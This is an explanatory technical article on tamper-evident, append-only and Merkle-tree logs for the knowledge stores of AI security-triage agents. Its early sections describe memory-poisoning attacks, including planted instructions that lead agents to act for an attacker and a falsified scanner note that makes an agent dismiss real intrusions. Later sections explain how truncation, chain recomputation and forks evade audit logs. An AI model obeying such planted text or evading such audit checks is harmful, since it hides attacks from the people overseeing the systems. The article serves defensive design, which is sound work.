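# Append-only, versioned and transparency-logged knowledge stores for AI security agents

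## What a security agent stores and what a silent edit can do

An append-only knowledge store holds reference material for an AI agent and accepts new records, but nobody can change or remove existing ones. A versioned store keeps its earlier states alongside the current one. A transparency-logged store also gives outsiders cryptographic evidence of what it contains and how it has grown. These designs have drawn interest for AI agents because an agent's decisions depend heavily on the text it looks up while working, so a person who can change that text unnoticed can change the decisions.

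In security operations, such a change could hide an attack. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for signs of intrusion. Its monitoring tools raise many alerts, often false alarms, and vendors now sell AI agents that do the first sorting. Microsoft Defender's Security Alert Triage Agent starts whenever a supported alert appears. It leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the alert malicious, but resolves the alert as a false positive if it judges it a false alarm. According to Google's product guide *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, an average investigation by Google's agent takes about a minute, and the agent ends it early when the alert looks low-risk.

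### What the agent reads

An agent's knowledge store is everything it retrieves from: documents, the search index over them, and the memories it has saved. Each stored item is an entry. The store's contents are based on what human analysts already use. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) describes SOC analysts weighing alerts against information about the organisation's machines, past events and threat intelligence (reports on attackers and their methods).

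Elastic's *AI Assistant Knowledge Base*, the documentation for a security assistant, gives a fuller list: asset lists, network configurations, on-call rotas, threat intelligence reports and vulnerability scans. Elastic has since deprecated this assistant in favour of Agent Builder. Knowledge stores can also hold runbooks, the step-by-step procedures for handling a type of incident. A post in Google's security community describes runbooks written as Markdown files for agents to load, and Microsoft lets customers upload their own operating procedures so that Security Copilot can align its recommendations with them.

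Other entries come from the agent's daily use. A user of Elastic's assistant could type "Remember" followed by a fact, and the assistant would save it as an entry. An analyst who corrects a verdict by Microsoft's triage agent can have the agent turn the correction into a "lesson" and apply it to similar alerts later. Some of these entries are suppression notes, which mark known activity as harmless. In its FAQ on Security Copilot agents, Microsoft gives the example of an analyst who explains that emails from hrtools.com come from a training vendor, and that the agent should not flag them as phishing unless the link leads to malware.

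An invented note of the same kind will serve as the running example:

> Host 10.2.0.14 is the approved vulnerability scanner. Its port scans are benign.

A vulnerability scanner probes an organisation's own machines for weaknesses, and it runs port scans to find out which network services answer. Intruders run port scans too, so monitoring tools raise alerts for both, and the note lets the agent close alerts from the approved machine. If someone changes the address in the note to 10.2.0.41, a machine that an attacker controls, the agent will retrieve the note the next time that machine scans the network and close a real alert as a false positive. An analyst could reopen the alert, and Microsoft points out that its own agents take no action that people cannot undo, but the analyst would need a reason to look.

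The swap also removes the genuine scanner's exemption, so its scans begin to produce open alerts that might make somebody curious. A careful attacker would instead leave the original note alone and insert a second one for 10.2.0.41. Both are silent edits, meaning changes, deletions or insertions in the store that leave no trace a reader or auditor would notice.

This example may not match any current product exactly. Microsoft's triage agent, for example, handles an alert named "Network Scanning Tool Detected" but accepts lessons only about email and collaboration alerts, so an analyst could not teach it the scanner note today.

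### From the writer to the prompt

An analyst, an automated feed or the agent itself writes the note as text, and the application saves it in a database. A model separate from the language model then computes an embedding of the text, which is a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get lists that are close together. A vector index stores these lists so that the system can find near neighbours quickly. When an alert arrives, the system computes an embedding for a query about the alert. It then looks up the nearest entries, a step called retrieval, and places their text in the prompt, which is the input the language model responds to.

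Retrieval gives little protection against the swapped address. The two versions of the scanner note differ only by a pair of transposed digits, so their embeddings will usually be close, and a query about port scans will retrieve the altered note as readily as the original.

People outside the security team may also contribute to the contents. In Elastic's design, a user could schedule a web crawler to index a site that publishes threat intelligence, then register the index as a knowledge source. The assistant gained access to new information as the index received it, so the people who wrote the site's pages were in effect writing entries.

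Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, give a compact notation for the cycle of writing and reading. Let M<sub>t</sub> be the state of the memory after work session t, let τ<sub>t</sub> be the record of that session, and let x<sub>t</sub> be the user's request. Then:

- M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>), where U is whatever process the system uses to write memories
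- c<sub>t</sub> = ρ(M<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>), where ρ is retrieval and c<sub>t</sub> is the text that goes into the prompt

Retrieval reads only the latest memory state. If an intruder replaces M<sub>t−1</sub> with an altered memory M′ between two sessions, the system computes ρ(M′, x<sub>t</sub>), and the calculation does not use the state that the last legitimate write produced.

An ordinary mutable database has the same gap. Updating the address overwrites the old value, and anyone with enough access can also set the "last modified" column. Many databases log recent changes for crash recovery, but they usually recycle that log after a while, and the administrator controls it. An auditor who opens the table a month later finds a well-formed note about 10.2.0.41 and has no earlier version to compare it with.

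Some products already record more than this. Microsoft's triage agent has a feedback page that lists the analyst's original words, the lesson the agent derived from them, the analyst's name and the date. In a June post on protecting AI memory, Microsoft (2026) says that Microsoft 365 Copilot writes an event to the organisation's audit log when a memory changes, and argues that investigators need to know what changed, when, why and from where. These records help with changes that pass through the application, but they are much weaker evidence against someone who can edit the underlying storage or the records themselves.

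### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same input always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. An auditor who hashed the scanner note on the day an analyst wrote it can hash the current note and compare the two hashes to see whether the text has changed. The saved hash has to be stored where the editor cannot change it. If it is in a column next to the note, whoever changes the note can recompute the hash and replace it. Saving hashes one at a time would be clumsy for a large store, and a Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes of many entries into a single one.

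To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute a signature over an exact sequence of bytes, which anyone with the matching public key can verify. A valid signature on the scanner note shows that someone with the analyst's private key signed that text, but not that the text is true or is the newest version. Deleting a note also leaves no invalid signature that would reveal the deletion.

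### Who might make the edit

How much a hash or a signature helps depends on what the attacker controls. Five adversaries need separate treatment:

- An outsider has no account and no access to the store. The outsider puts text where the agent will read it, such as a web page, an email or a threat report, and the agent or a crawler saves it by a permitted route.
- A thief of a writer's credentials logs in as an analyst and changes the scanner note through the normal interface. The system records the change, under the analyst's name.
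- A database administrator can alter rows directly, along with any timestamps or audit tables in the same database, but does not necessarily hold the keys that sign entries.
- The operator of the storage or the log runs the machines underneath. This might be a cloud provider, or an intruder who has taken over its systems. The operator can discard records, bring back an old copy of the store, or show one history to the agent and another to the auditor.
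- A holder of the signing keys can put a valid signature on anything, including a false history written from scratch.

One person may play several of these parts. In a small team the database administrator may well look after the signing keys too.

Research on agent memory has concentrated on outside attackers. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who cannot read or modify the memory, change the agent's instructions or impersonate the user, and it puts anyone with privileged access out of scope. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) goes further and calls threat models impractical if they require direct access to the memory store or the user's credentials. That criticism is fair for research on personal assistants but weaker for a security operations centre, where the intruder under investigation may already have stolen an employee's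 password or an administrator's account.

The distinction also shows a limit of history-keeping. When an outsider's text becomes a poisoned entry, meaning one whose content an attacker chose, it enters the store through an ordinary write. An append-only log would record that write accurately and show no tampering, because no stored entry was altered.

### Evidence that memory poisoning happens

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory comes from advertising. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 real businesses, that tried to plant something in an assistant's memory. Typically, a website's "Summarize with AI" button opened the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. One of the companies was a security vendor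 promoting itself to general-purpose assistants, but none of the prompts targeted a security product. Microsoft counted attempts, and says their effectiveness varied by assistant and over time.

Yang and colleagues tested how a poisoned text in memory affects an agent's later work. They inserted an attacker's instruction once, into the output of one tool, and then had the agent continue with ordinary tasks. Across five memory systems, the instruction's original wording led the agent to carry out the attacker's aim in at least one later session in 14.5% of runs with the most resistant system and 45.7% with the least resistant. After an automated process refined the wording, the range was 30.1% to 71.0%. The attack rarely failed at the storage step. One system, Graphiti, stored some form of the original instruction in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only a third of later tasks. The tasks were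 office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, so the percentages do not carry over to alert triage.

*Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) comes closer to security work. Noor and Jiang attacked SED, a research system that learns rules from attacks on an agent and applies them to later requests. They hid an instruction in content the agent would read, telling it to add an outside user to a private Slack channel. The agent obeyed. SED correctly recognised the episode as harmful, but learned a rule so broad that it also blocked legitimate membership requests. The agent completed 50 out of 50 such requests before the poisoned episode and 18 out of 50 after it. The attack made the defence too strict, which is the opposite of what happens with the scanner note, and SED still blocked the original kind of injection in all 60 trials. Five more direct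 attempts to corrupt what SED learned or how it judged failed. The poisoning also required the agent to obey the hidden instruction, and three of the newer models that Noor and Jiang tried did not.

*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) is about the poisoning of AI security agents' knowledge. Microsoft's cases and the experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Noor and Jiang show that what an attacker plants in a memory can persist and change later behaviour. None of them involved a commercial security product, and in all of them the text arrived by a permitted route, so they are not evidence that administrators or storage operators have been quietly rewriting agents' notes. The reason to guard against such edits is that administrators and storage operators have the access to make them.

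### Two separate tests

Any store design can be assessed by whether it makes a silent edit detectable and whether it lets the team restore a clean earlier state. A store may do one without doing the other.

An auditor who saved only the SHA-256 hash of the scanner note can prove that today's note differs from the original, but cannot recover the correct address from the hash and has to find it elsewhere. A team that copies its whole database every night without comparing the copies has the correct address in an old snapshot, but does not know that it is needed. If the team keeps snapshots for 30 days and finds the problem on day 40, every remaining snapshot contains the wrong address.

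Such a delay is a realistic worry. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 435 works about agents with lasting memory, notes that a poisoned memory can take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. It also calls rollback the rarest capability in the life cycle of an agent's stored state. The feedback page of Microsoft's triage agent, for example, gives an auditor a good deal to examine, but administrators can manage lessons only one at a time, and removing the agent deletes all the feedback. If an administrator discovered that a stolen account had submitted forty lessons, they would have to find and reject each one by hand.

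## Write-once storage and hash-chained audit logs

A team that wants to be able to recover the scanner's correct address can keep the note in write-once storage, which prevents anyone from overwriting or deleting a file until a set retention period ends. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this as Object Lock, a feature of its S3 file-storage service. S3 keeps files ("objects") in containers ("buckets"), and Object Lock works only in buckets with versioning turned on, which allows several versions of a file under one name. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that each lock protects a single version. The lock does not stop anyone from adding a newer version under the same name.

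### The scanner note under Object Lock

Suppose the team saves the scanner note as a file on 1 March, in a bucket with a default retention period of 90 days. S3 adds 90 days to the version's creation time and stores the result, 30 May, in the version's metadata. Until then, S3 rejects any request to delete that particular version with an "access denied" error. Users with the right permission can extend the period. From 30 May somebody can delete the version, but it stays in the bucket until they do.

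On 10 March an intruder using an analyst's stolen password uploads a file with the same name, but with the address changed to 10.2.0.41. S3 accepts it as the current version and keeps the original locked as an older version. An application that requests the file without specifying a version gets the newest one, so the agent reads the attacker's address. The default retention period also applies to the new version, so S3 now protects the false note until 8 June.

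Deletion works in a similar way. If the intruder sends a delete request without a version number, S3 reports success and puts a "delete marker" on top of the original. The agent no longer finds the note, although the locked text is still there.

Object Lock therefore works well for restoring data but less well for detecting edits. Anyone who lists the versions can find the address 10.2.0.14 and upload it again. But uploading a new version is a permitted operation, so it triggers no alert from the lock, and the team learns of the edit only if somebody compares the versions.

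The strength of the lock depends on its mode:

- In governance mode, a user with a special permission can delete a locked version or change its retention settings. The request has to include a header asking S3 to bypass the lock, but AWS's web console sends that header by default. An administrator who has the permission can therefore delete a locked note from the console as if it had no lock.
- In compliance mode, no user can delete the version or shorten its retention period, and this includes the root user, who has full control of the AWS account. According to AWS, the only way to remove the version early is to delete the whole account.

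A team can also place a legal hold on a version. The hold has no end date and protects the version even after its retention period ends, so it is useful for an investigation of unknown length. But any user with permission to manage legal holds can lift one, so a hold is a poor defence against a dishonest administrator.

Compliance mode prevents an administrator or someone with stolen credentials from destroying the original note. It relies on AWS to enforce the lock, so a team worried about someone deleting its account would want another copy elsewhere. Many agents search a database or vector index rather than files in a bucket. For these agents, the write-once bucket holds copies of the entries or a log of changes to them, while the live store remains editable.

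### Linking the records with hashes

A hash chain is a log in which each record includes the hash of the one before it. For record i,

h(i) = H(entry(i) || h(i−1))

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, || means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h(0) is a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros. The log stores each entry together with its hash.

In a log of four records, the scanner note is record 2. If an intruder changes the address in record 2 but not the hashes, a verifier that recomputes H(entry(2) || h(1)) gets a value that differs from the stored h(2). If the intruder replaces h(2) as well, the mismatch moves to record 3, because the log computed h(3) from the old h(2). Removing record 2, or inserting another record after it, also causes a mismatch.

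To protect a knowledge store with such a log, the application appends a record whenever it adds or changes an entry. An auditor can then compare the latest logged text of the scanner note with the text in the live database. If someone has edited the note directly in the database, the log has no record of the change, so the two texts will differ. If the log contains the full text of every entry, the team can also rebuild the store from it.

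An intruder can cut the newest records off a plain hash chain without being detected. Removing records 3 and 4 from a four-record chain leaves two records that still verify, because record 2 doesn't depend on later records. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and consider it realistic, because the last records before a break-in are the ones an intruder would most want to remove. An intruder can also edit the final record, because no later record contains its hash.

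An intruder who can write to the whole log can also recompute the chain. The hash function is public, so after changing the scanner note the intruder calculates new values for h(2), h(3) and h(4), and every check succeeds. The nr-vault extension, which stores passwords and keys for the TYPO3 web publishing system, had this weakness. TYPO3's *ADR-023* (2026) records that the extension's plain SHA-256 chain could reveal accidental corruption or a naive edit, but an attacker with database access could recalculate the hashes. A security review found the gap, and the developers decided to add a secret key.

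Checking a single record is also slow. To show that the scanner note belongs to a log whose latest hash is h(n), a verifier has to work through every record after it. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimate that proving that a randomly chosen event is in a log of 80 million could take 800 MB of data. On average 40 million records follow such an event, so the estimate works out to 20 bytes per record. Their own design, based on a Merkle tree, needed a 3 KB proof. The linear scan hardly matters for a knowledge store with a few thousand entries, but it would for a log of everything a busy agent does.

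### Keys that change with every record

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value computed from a message and a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce the right value for an altered message. The nr-vault extension now uses MACs in its chain and keeps the master key outside the database, so a database administrator who edits a row cannot repair the chain.

The fields included in the hash matter as much as the key. TYPO3's *Audit evidence* describes a version of the nr-vault chain that covered who had done what and when, but not whether the action had succeeded, so an attacker could reverse the recorded outcome without breaking the chain. An attacker could also change the user's name and role until a later version added them. Similarly, if a chain over scanner notes covered the text but not the author, an intruder could attribute a false note to somebody else.

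A fixed key does not help if the intruder takes over the machine that writes the log, because the key has to be available there. Two pairs of cryptographers worked on this problem in the late 1990s, and their answer goes by the name of forward integrity: records made before a break-in stay protected even if the intruder obtains the current key. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, do it as follows:

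1. Before logging starts, the logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere agree on a secret key, A(0).
2. For record j, the logging machine extends the hash chain and uses key A(j) to compute a MAC over the new chain value.
3. It then hashes A(j) to produce A(j+1), and erases A(j).

An intruder who breaks in after record 100 finds the key for record 101. The intruder can hash it repeatedly to get all the later keys, but cannot reverse the hash to get the earlier ones. If the scanner note is record 2, the intruder can delete it but cannot write a replacement with a valid MAC. The trusted machine kept A(0), so it can calculate every key and check every record. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) gives formal definitions and constructions with security proofs, and applies them to access logs. It is the full version of a paper that dates back to 1998.

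The scheme doesn't protect anything the machine writes after the break-in, when the intruder controls what goes into the log. It also works only if the old keys have been erased. Python programs cannot wipe a secret from memory, according to the documentation of waxseal, an open-source audit log for AI agents that offers such keys. A storage operator who keeps copies of the machine's disk or memory might recover an old key from them.

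Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice missing records the next time the two machines communicated, but Ma and Tsudik disagreed. If the intruder cuts the log back to record 60, the remaining 60 records all have valid MACs, so the trusted machine can't detect the cut unless it already has information that the log should be longer. The intruder can't add records after number 60 because the key for record 61 no longer exists, so the log stops there. That would look odd on a busy server but normal for notes that analysts change twice a week.

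Ma and Tsudik also described an attack on a verification shortcut. To check the log while it is still on the logging machine, an auditor sends only the latest chain value and its MAC to the trusted machine. An intruder can edit an old note, recompute the chain from there to the end, and use the stolen key to put a valid MAC on the newest record. The check then passes. The MACs on the older records are wrong, but nobody finds out until the trusted machine receives the full log and checks each MAC.

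Their remedy is to combine all the MACs or signatures into a single running value and erase the individual ones. An intruder then cannot remove the last forty records' contribution from that value. The drawback is that checking one record requires the whole log, unless the system keeps the individual signatures and uses a more elaborate scheme.

### Keeping the latest hash out of reach

Storing the log's length and latest hash where the attacker can't reach them, known as anchoring, makes all these attacks harder. The nr-vault extension can write an anchor containing the newest record's number and hash, along with the time. A later verification run checks that the log has not become shorter and that the anchored record still has the same hash. If the anchor lists record 4,821 and the log now ends at 4,700, someone has removed records. If an intruder has rebuilt the entire chain around a false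 scanner note, the hash of record 4,821 will differ from the anchored one.

TYPO3 warns that an attacker who controls a machine can truncate an anchor file stored on it, and advises sending anchors to another system. The waxseal documentation suggests using a public timestamping service or pushing a commit to a remote code repository. Schneier and Kelsey proposed that logging machines record each other's latest hashes, so that an intruder would have to alter logs on several machines.

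Write-once storage is another good place to keep anchors. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one, and that prevention needs something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. A team could save each anchor as a new object in a compliance-mode bucket, preferably with the record number in the object's name. If every anchor had the same name, an intruder could upload a false one as a newer version, and a verifier that checks only the latest version would accept it.

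An intruder who takes over the log can rewrite any record made since the last anchor, and the log will still match that anchor. The interval between anchors therefore determines how much recent history is at risk.

### Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) presents a log for AI agents that combines these techniques. The log records each action an agent takes, including the proposed tool call, any human approval, what ran and what changed. It also records hashes of the sources the agent had retrieved. In the scanner note example, an investigator who discovered the false address could search for the hash of the altered note and list every alert that the agent closed after reading it.

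The recorder adds each event to a hash chain. After every 100 events it builds a Merkle tree over the batch and combines the tree's hash with the previous batch's result:

R(t) = H(M(t) || R(t−1))

M(t) is the Merkle tree's hash for batch t, and R(t) is the value the system anchors on a public blockchain. Only hashes go onto the blockchain. The operator keeps the events, and can encrypt them and later give an auditor the keys to particular events.

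Bindschaedler and colleagues tested detection by generating a log of 10,000 artificial events and tampering with it at ten positions, including the last two. Each percentage is the share of the ten tampering attempts that a configuration detected.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and Merkle batches | With blockchain anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
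| Reorder records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed the edit and the deletion at the last record, as the formula predicts. Merkle batching caught both because the system had saved a hash of every record when it closed the batch. The 10,000 events divided evenly into batches of 100, so the last record was in a closed batch. In a log of 10,050 events, the final 50 would not yet have been protected this way.

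A fork is a second history that matches the original up to some point and then continues differently. Each branch is valid on its own, so only the anchors exposed the fork. An intruder who edits the scanner note and recomputes everything after it creates such a fork. The 90% and 100% detection rates for edits apply to an attacker who does not recompute. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that, after a compromise, detecting that the end of the log has been cut off requires a copy on another machine.

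The system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. These figures are totals, although the abstract presents them as overhead added by the system. Plain logging alone took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes. Processing at the end of a batch could take around 30 milliseconds. Both delays are negligible compared with a language model call.

Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures combine computation measured on a test network with assumed prices. At one event per second, a batch of 100 leaves at most 100 seconds of history exposed. In a store of security notes with 20 changes a day, the same batch size would leave up to five days exposed, so a team would do better to anchor at fixed time intervals.

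The evidence for security operations is still limited. Apart from the artificial events, the evaluation used only 38 events from a coding agent, replayed to measure speed, and it did not compare the system with signed digests or timestamping services. The recorder also misses any action that does not pass through it, and if the operator loses the stored events, the hashes on the blockchain cannot restore them.

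Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend the blockchain mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on anyone to trust. For an internal audit, they consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient. Most security teams guarding their own notes face internal audits rather than such disputes.

### Digests signed by the cloud provider

AWS customers can get a hash-chained log from CloudTrail, which records activity in their account and delivers the log files to an S3 bucket. If the customer turns on integrity validation, CloudTrail also delivers a digest file every hour. According to AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure*, each digest contains the names and hashes of that hour's log files and the signature of the previous digest. AWS signs each digest with a private key that the customer never holds. A validation command starts from the newest digest and works backwards,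 checking each signature and log file.

CloudTrail produces a digest even for an hour with no activity, so an auditor can tell that hour from one whose records someone deleted. Truncation can go unnoticed in a log where the two look the same.

The customer's own administrator can damage or delete the files but cannot forge a digest to match. An administrator can also switch validation off. AWS creates no digests for log files delivered while it is off and starts a new chain when validation resumes, so an auditor would see a gap but could not verify what happened during it. AWS also notes that the command checks only log files listed in a digest. If someone added a fake log file to the bucket, the command would not flag it, though an auditor could notice that the file was missing from the detailed results.

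This arrangement depends on trusting AWS, which writes the logs, signs the digests and publishes the keys for checking them. An intruder who controlled AWS's signing system could issue a false history that verified correctly. That risk is probably acceptable for a team mainly worried about its own staff and stolen accounts, but the arrangement does not protect against a dishonest storage operator.

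### When an honest log fails verification

Verification can also fail without tampering. If CloudTrail has trouble delivering digests, it may later deliver them out of order, and AWS says the chain can appear broken in the meantime. A digest moved to a different bucket also fails validation, even if its contents are unchanged.

Changing the record format can make all existing records fail verification at once. Suppose a team adds an expiry date to its security notes and updates the verifier to include the new field in every hash. The old notes were hashed without that field, so their hashes no longer match. Saving the same data again can also change its hash if the software puts the fields in a different order. Agent Flight Recorder avoids this second problem by using an encoding with fixed rules for field order and numbers.

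The nr-vault extension gives each row a number that identifies the hashing rules used for it, so old rows still verify under the old rules. This allowed an attacker to relabel a row as the oldest format, which used no key, and compute a valid hash for it. The current format includes the number in the hash, and the verifier reports any row whose number is lower than the previous row's.

Legitimate maintenance can also trigger alerts. If an administrator deliberately empties the nr-vault log, every verification reports a violation until someone resets the anchor. The extension records that reset in the new chain. Changing the master key without renewing the anchor also produces a critical warning.

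The waxseal library distinguishes "broken" records from "unverifiable" ones. If the installed version does not recognise a record's format, the library reports the record as unverifiable, with a different exit code, so that rolling back to an older version does not raise a tampering alarm. Its developers cite an August 2026 incident involving beads, a memory tool for AI agents. According to the beads recovery guide, running version 1.2.1 even once upgraded the local database from format 53 to format 65. The replacement, version 1.2.2, supported only format 53 and would not open the upgraded database. No hash check failed and no data was lost. The guide describes the repair as a two-minute job, but an agent that depended on those memories would have had to work without them until somebody did it.

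The milder label can also help an attacker hide tampering. According to its description, waxseal checks a record's format before recomputing the record's own hash. If an intruder altered the scanner note and also gave it an unknown format label, waxseal would apparently report the record as "unverifiable" rather than "broken". A team that has not just changed its software should therefore investigate an unverifiable record as it would a broken one.

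## Merkle-tree logs: proving that an entry is present and that history only grew

To check one scanner note in a hash chain, an auditor has to process every record after it. The check takes much less work in a transparency log, which is an append-only log built on a Merkle tree. The log's operator can use the tree to prove to outsiders what the log contains and that it has only grown.

### Certificate Transparency

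The best-known transparency logs contain website certificates. A certificate identifies a website's public key, and browsers accept it if a certificate authority they trust has signed it. In 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued fraudulent certificates. Browsers accepted them because the signatures were valid, and the owners of the impersonated websites had no reliable way to learn that the certificates existed.

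Google engineers started work on Certificate Transparency the same year. Certificate authorities now submit the certificates they issue to public logs, which website owners can watch for certificates they never requested. Since 2018, Chrome has required all new certificates to be logged. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* explains that the logs do not stop an authority from issuing a bad certificate, but they let the people affected find out. A log of security notes likewise does not prevent bad notes from being written.

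Laurie and colleagues add that the same mechanism could log any kind of binary data. Their 2021 document, RFC 9162, replaced RFC 6962 from 2013. (RFCs are numbered documents that specify internet protocols, among other things.) Certificate authorities and browsers have stayed with the older version, but both versions define the same tree.

### How the log builds its tree

The log hashes each entry to make a leaf. It then hashes the leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root. There are two formulas:

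- leaf hash = H(0x00 || entry)
- node hash = H(0x01 || left || right)

H is SHA-256, || again means joining data end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. "Left" and "right" are the two hashes directly below the node.

Suppose a team's log has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and the scanner note is entry 4. In the diagram, L4 is the note's leaf hash, T(4–5) is the hash of the part of the tree that covers entries 4 and 5, and T(0–7) is the root.

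```
                  T(0–7)
             /              \
        T(0–3)              T(4–7)
       /      \            /      \
   T(0–1)    T(2–3)    T(4–5)    T(6–7)
   /   \     /   \     /   \     /   \
  L0   L1   L2   L3   L4   L5   L6   L7
```

A log can have any number of entries, not just a power of two. The left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, and the right branch takes the rest. When this log had six entries, the left branch covered entries 0 to 3 and the right branch covered 4 and 5.

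The operator periodically signs a statement of the log's size and root hash, called a checkpoint or, in Certificate Transparency, a signed tree head. The checkpoint for the log above would contain the size 8, the root hash T(0–7) and the operator's signature.

The two prefixes prevent an attacker from passing off an entry as an internal node of the tree. Without them, an attacker could submit a 64-byte entry made of two hashes joined together, the first of which is the hash of a false scanner note. The log would hash this entry the same way it hashes a node's two children. The attacker could later present the false note with a proof that is one hash too long, and a verifier that does not check the proof's length would accept it. Anyone who had read the log would have seen only 64 bytes that looked random. With the prefixes, the input for a leaf starts with a different byte from the input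 for a node, so the two calculations no longer give the same hash.

### Checking that the scanner note is present

An auditor has the text of the scanner note and the checkpoint for size 8, and asks the operator for an inclusion proof. The operator sends three hashes: L5, T(6–7) and T(0–3). The auditor then works up the tree:

1. L4 = H(0x00 || note)
2. T(4–5) = H(0x01 || L4 || L5)
3. T(4–7) = H(0x01 || T(4–5) || T(6–7))
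4. T(0–7) = H(0x01 || T(0–3) || T(4–7))

If the last hash equals the root in the checkpoint, the auditor knows the note is in the log without having seen any of the other seven entries.

The proof also establishes the note's position, because the entry number determines which hash goes on the left at each step. The number 4 is 100 in binary. Reading from the right, a 0 means that the hash from the proof goes on the right, and a 1 means that it goes on the left. This gives the order right, right, left, as in steps 2 to 4. (In a log whose size is not a power of two, some entries skip a level, so the verifier also uses the log's size.)

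Crosby and Wallach point out that the operator needs to sign only the statement of the root, not the proof itself, because the proof's hashes can be checked against that root.

### Checking that the log has only grown

Suppose the auditor also saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries. To show that the newer log only adds to the older one, the operator sends a consistency proof, which here also has three hashes: T(4–5), T(6–7) and T(0–3).

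The auditor first recomputes the old root:

T(0–5) = H(0x01 || T(0–3) || T(4–5))

and then the new one:

T(4–7) = H(0x01 || T(4–5) || T(6–7))

T(0–7) = H(0x01 || T(0–3) || T(4–7))

Each result should match the root in the corresponding checkpoint. Both calculations use the same values for T(0–3) and T(4–5), which together cover all six old entries, so if both roots match, the first six entries are identical in the two logs. The auditor can then discard the old checkpoint and keep the new one for the next check.

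### What happens when somebody alters the note

Suppose an intruder changes the address in the scanner note to 10.2.0.41 after the auditor saved the size-6 checkpoint. If the intruder edits the note only in the database that the agent reads, the note's leaf hash no longer equals L4, which changes every hash above it in the auditor's calculation. The resulting root does not match the checkpoint, so the inclusion check fails. The consistency check still passes because the log itself is intact.

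An intruder who controls the log and its signing key can also replace entry 4, recompute the four hashes on the path to the root and sign a new checkpoint for size 8. The inclusion check now passes for the false note, but the consistency check fails because its proof must include a value for T(4–5). The new value gives the wrong root for size 6, and the old value gives the wrong root for size 8.

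The table shows the results for these and some other changes.

| What the intruder does | Inclusion check on the text the agent reads | Consistency check against the size-6 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the note in the database only | Fails | Passes |
| Changes the note in the database and the log, and signs a new checkpoint | Passes | Fails |
| Adds a second note to the database without logging it | Fails, because no valid proof exists | Passes |
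| Deletes the note from the database only | No text to check | Passes |
| Adds a second note through the normal interface | Passes | Passes |

An auditor would discover the deletion by comparing the database with the log. The second note added through the normal interface is harder to detect because the database and the log are both working correctly, so somebody has to read the entry and recognise that it is false.

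As with the anchors of a hash chain, an auditor can detect a rebuilt log only with a checkpoint they saved before the edit. Without one, both checks would pass. The intruder could also show the original log to the auditor and the altered one to the agent. This is called a split view, and independent witnesses are used to detect it.

An inclusion proof also does not show that an entry is up to date. If an analyst records a new address for the scanner as entry 7, entry 4 stays in the log and its proof remains valid. An agent given entry 4 and its proof would have no reason to doubt the old address unless it also knew about entry 7.

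### How the proofs grow

Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the longest inclusion proof. An inclusion proof for a log of a million entries therefore needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, since each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long. According to Laurie and colleagues, a consistency proof needs at most one more hash than the longest inclusion proof. An inclusion proof for a store of 5,000 notes needs up to 13 hashes, or 416 bytes.

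*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system that runs on the user's own computer and records AI agents' actions in an RFC 6962 tree. At 10,000 entries, its inclusion proofs were 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second. It protects the log against the agents but not against someone with full control of the computer, who could stop the program, edit the stored records and rebuild the tree.

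Much of this design predates Certificate Transparency. Crosby and Wallach described their "history tree" in 2009, and RFC 9162 says its own tree is essentially the same except in how it handles incomplete trees. Crosby and Wallach tested theirs on system logs of four million events, collected over 106 hours from 13 of their department's servers at Rice University. They replayed these logs 20 times to get the 80 million events in their main comparison with hash chains.

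Their program could add 1,750 events a second on one processor core. Signing took 83% of the processing time, and they calculated that the rate would rise to 10,500 a second if other processors did the signing. The servers had averaged only ten events a second.

The program could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, which were in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the whole log, because it had to wait for the disk. The tree took up 13.6 GB, almost as much as the 14.0 GB of events. These figures are mainly of historical interest, since disks are faster now and the program used SHA-1 and 1024-bit DSA signatures, which are both obsolete.

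Crosby and Wallach's argument about auditing has held up better. An operator who knows that nobody will check a new entry or checkpoint can tamper with it without being caught, so Crosby and Wallach required every client to pass each new checkpoint to auditors immediately.

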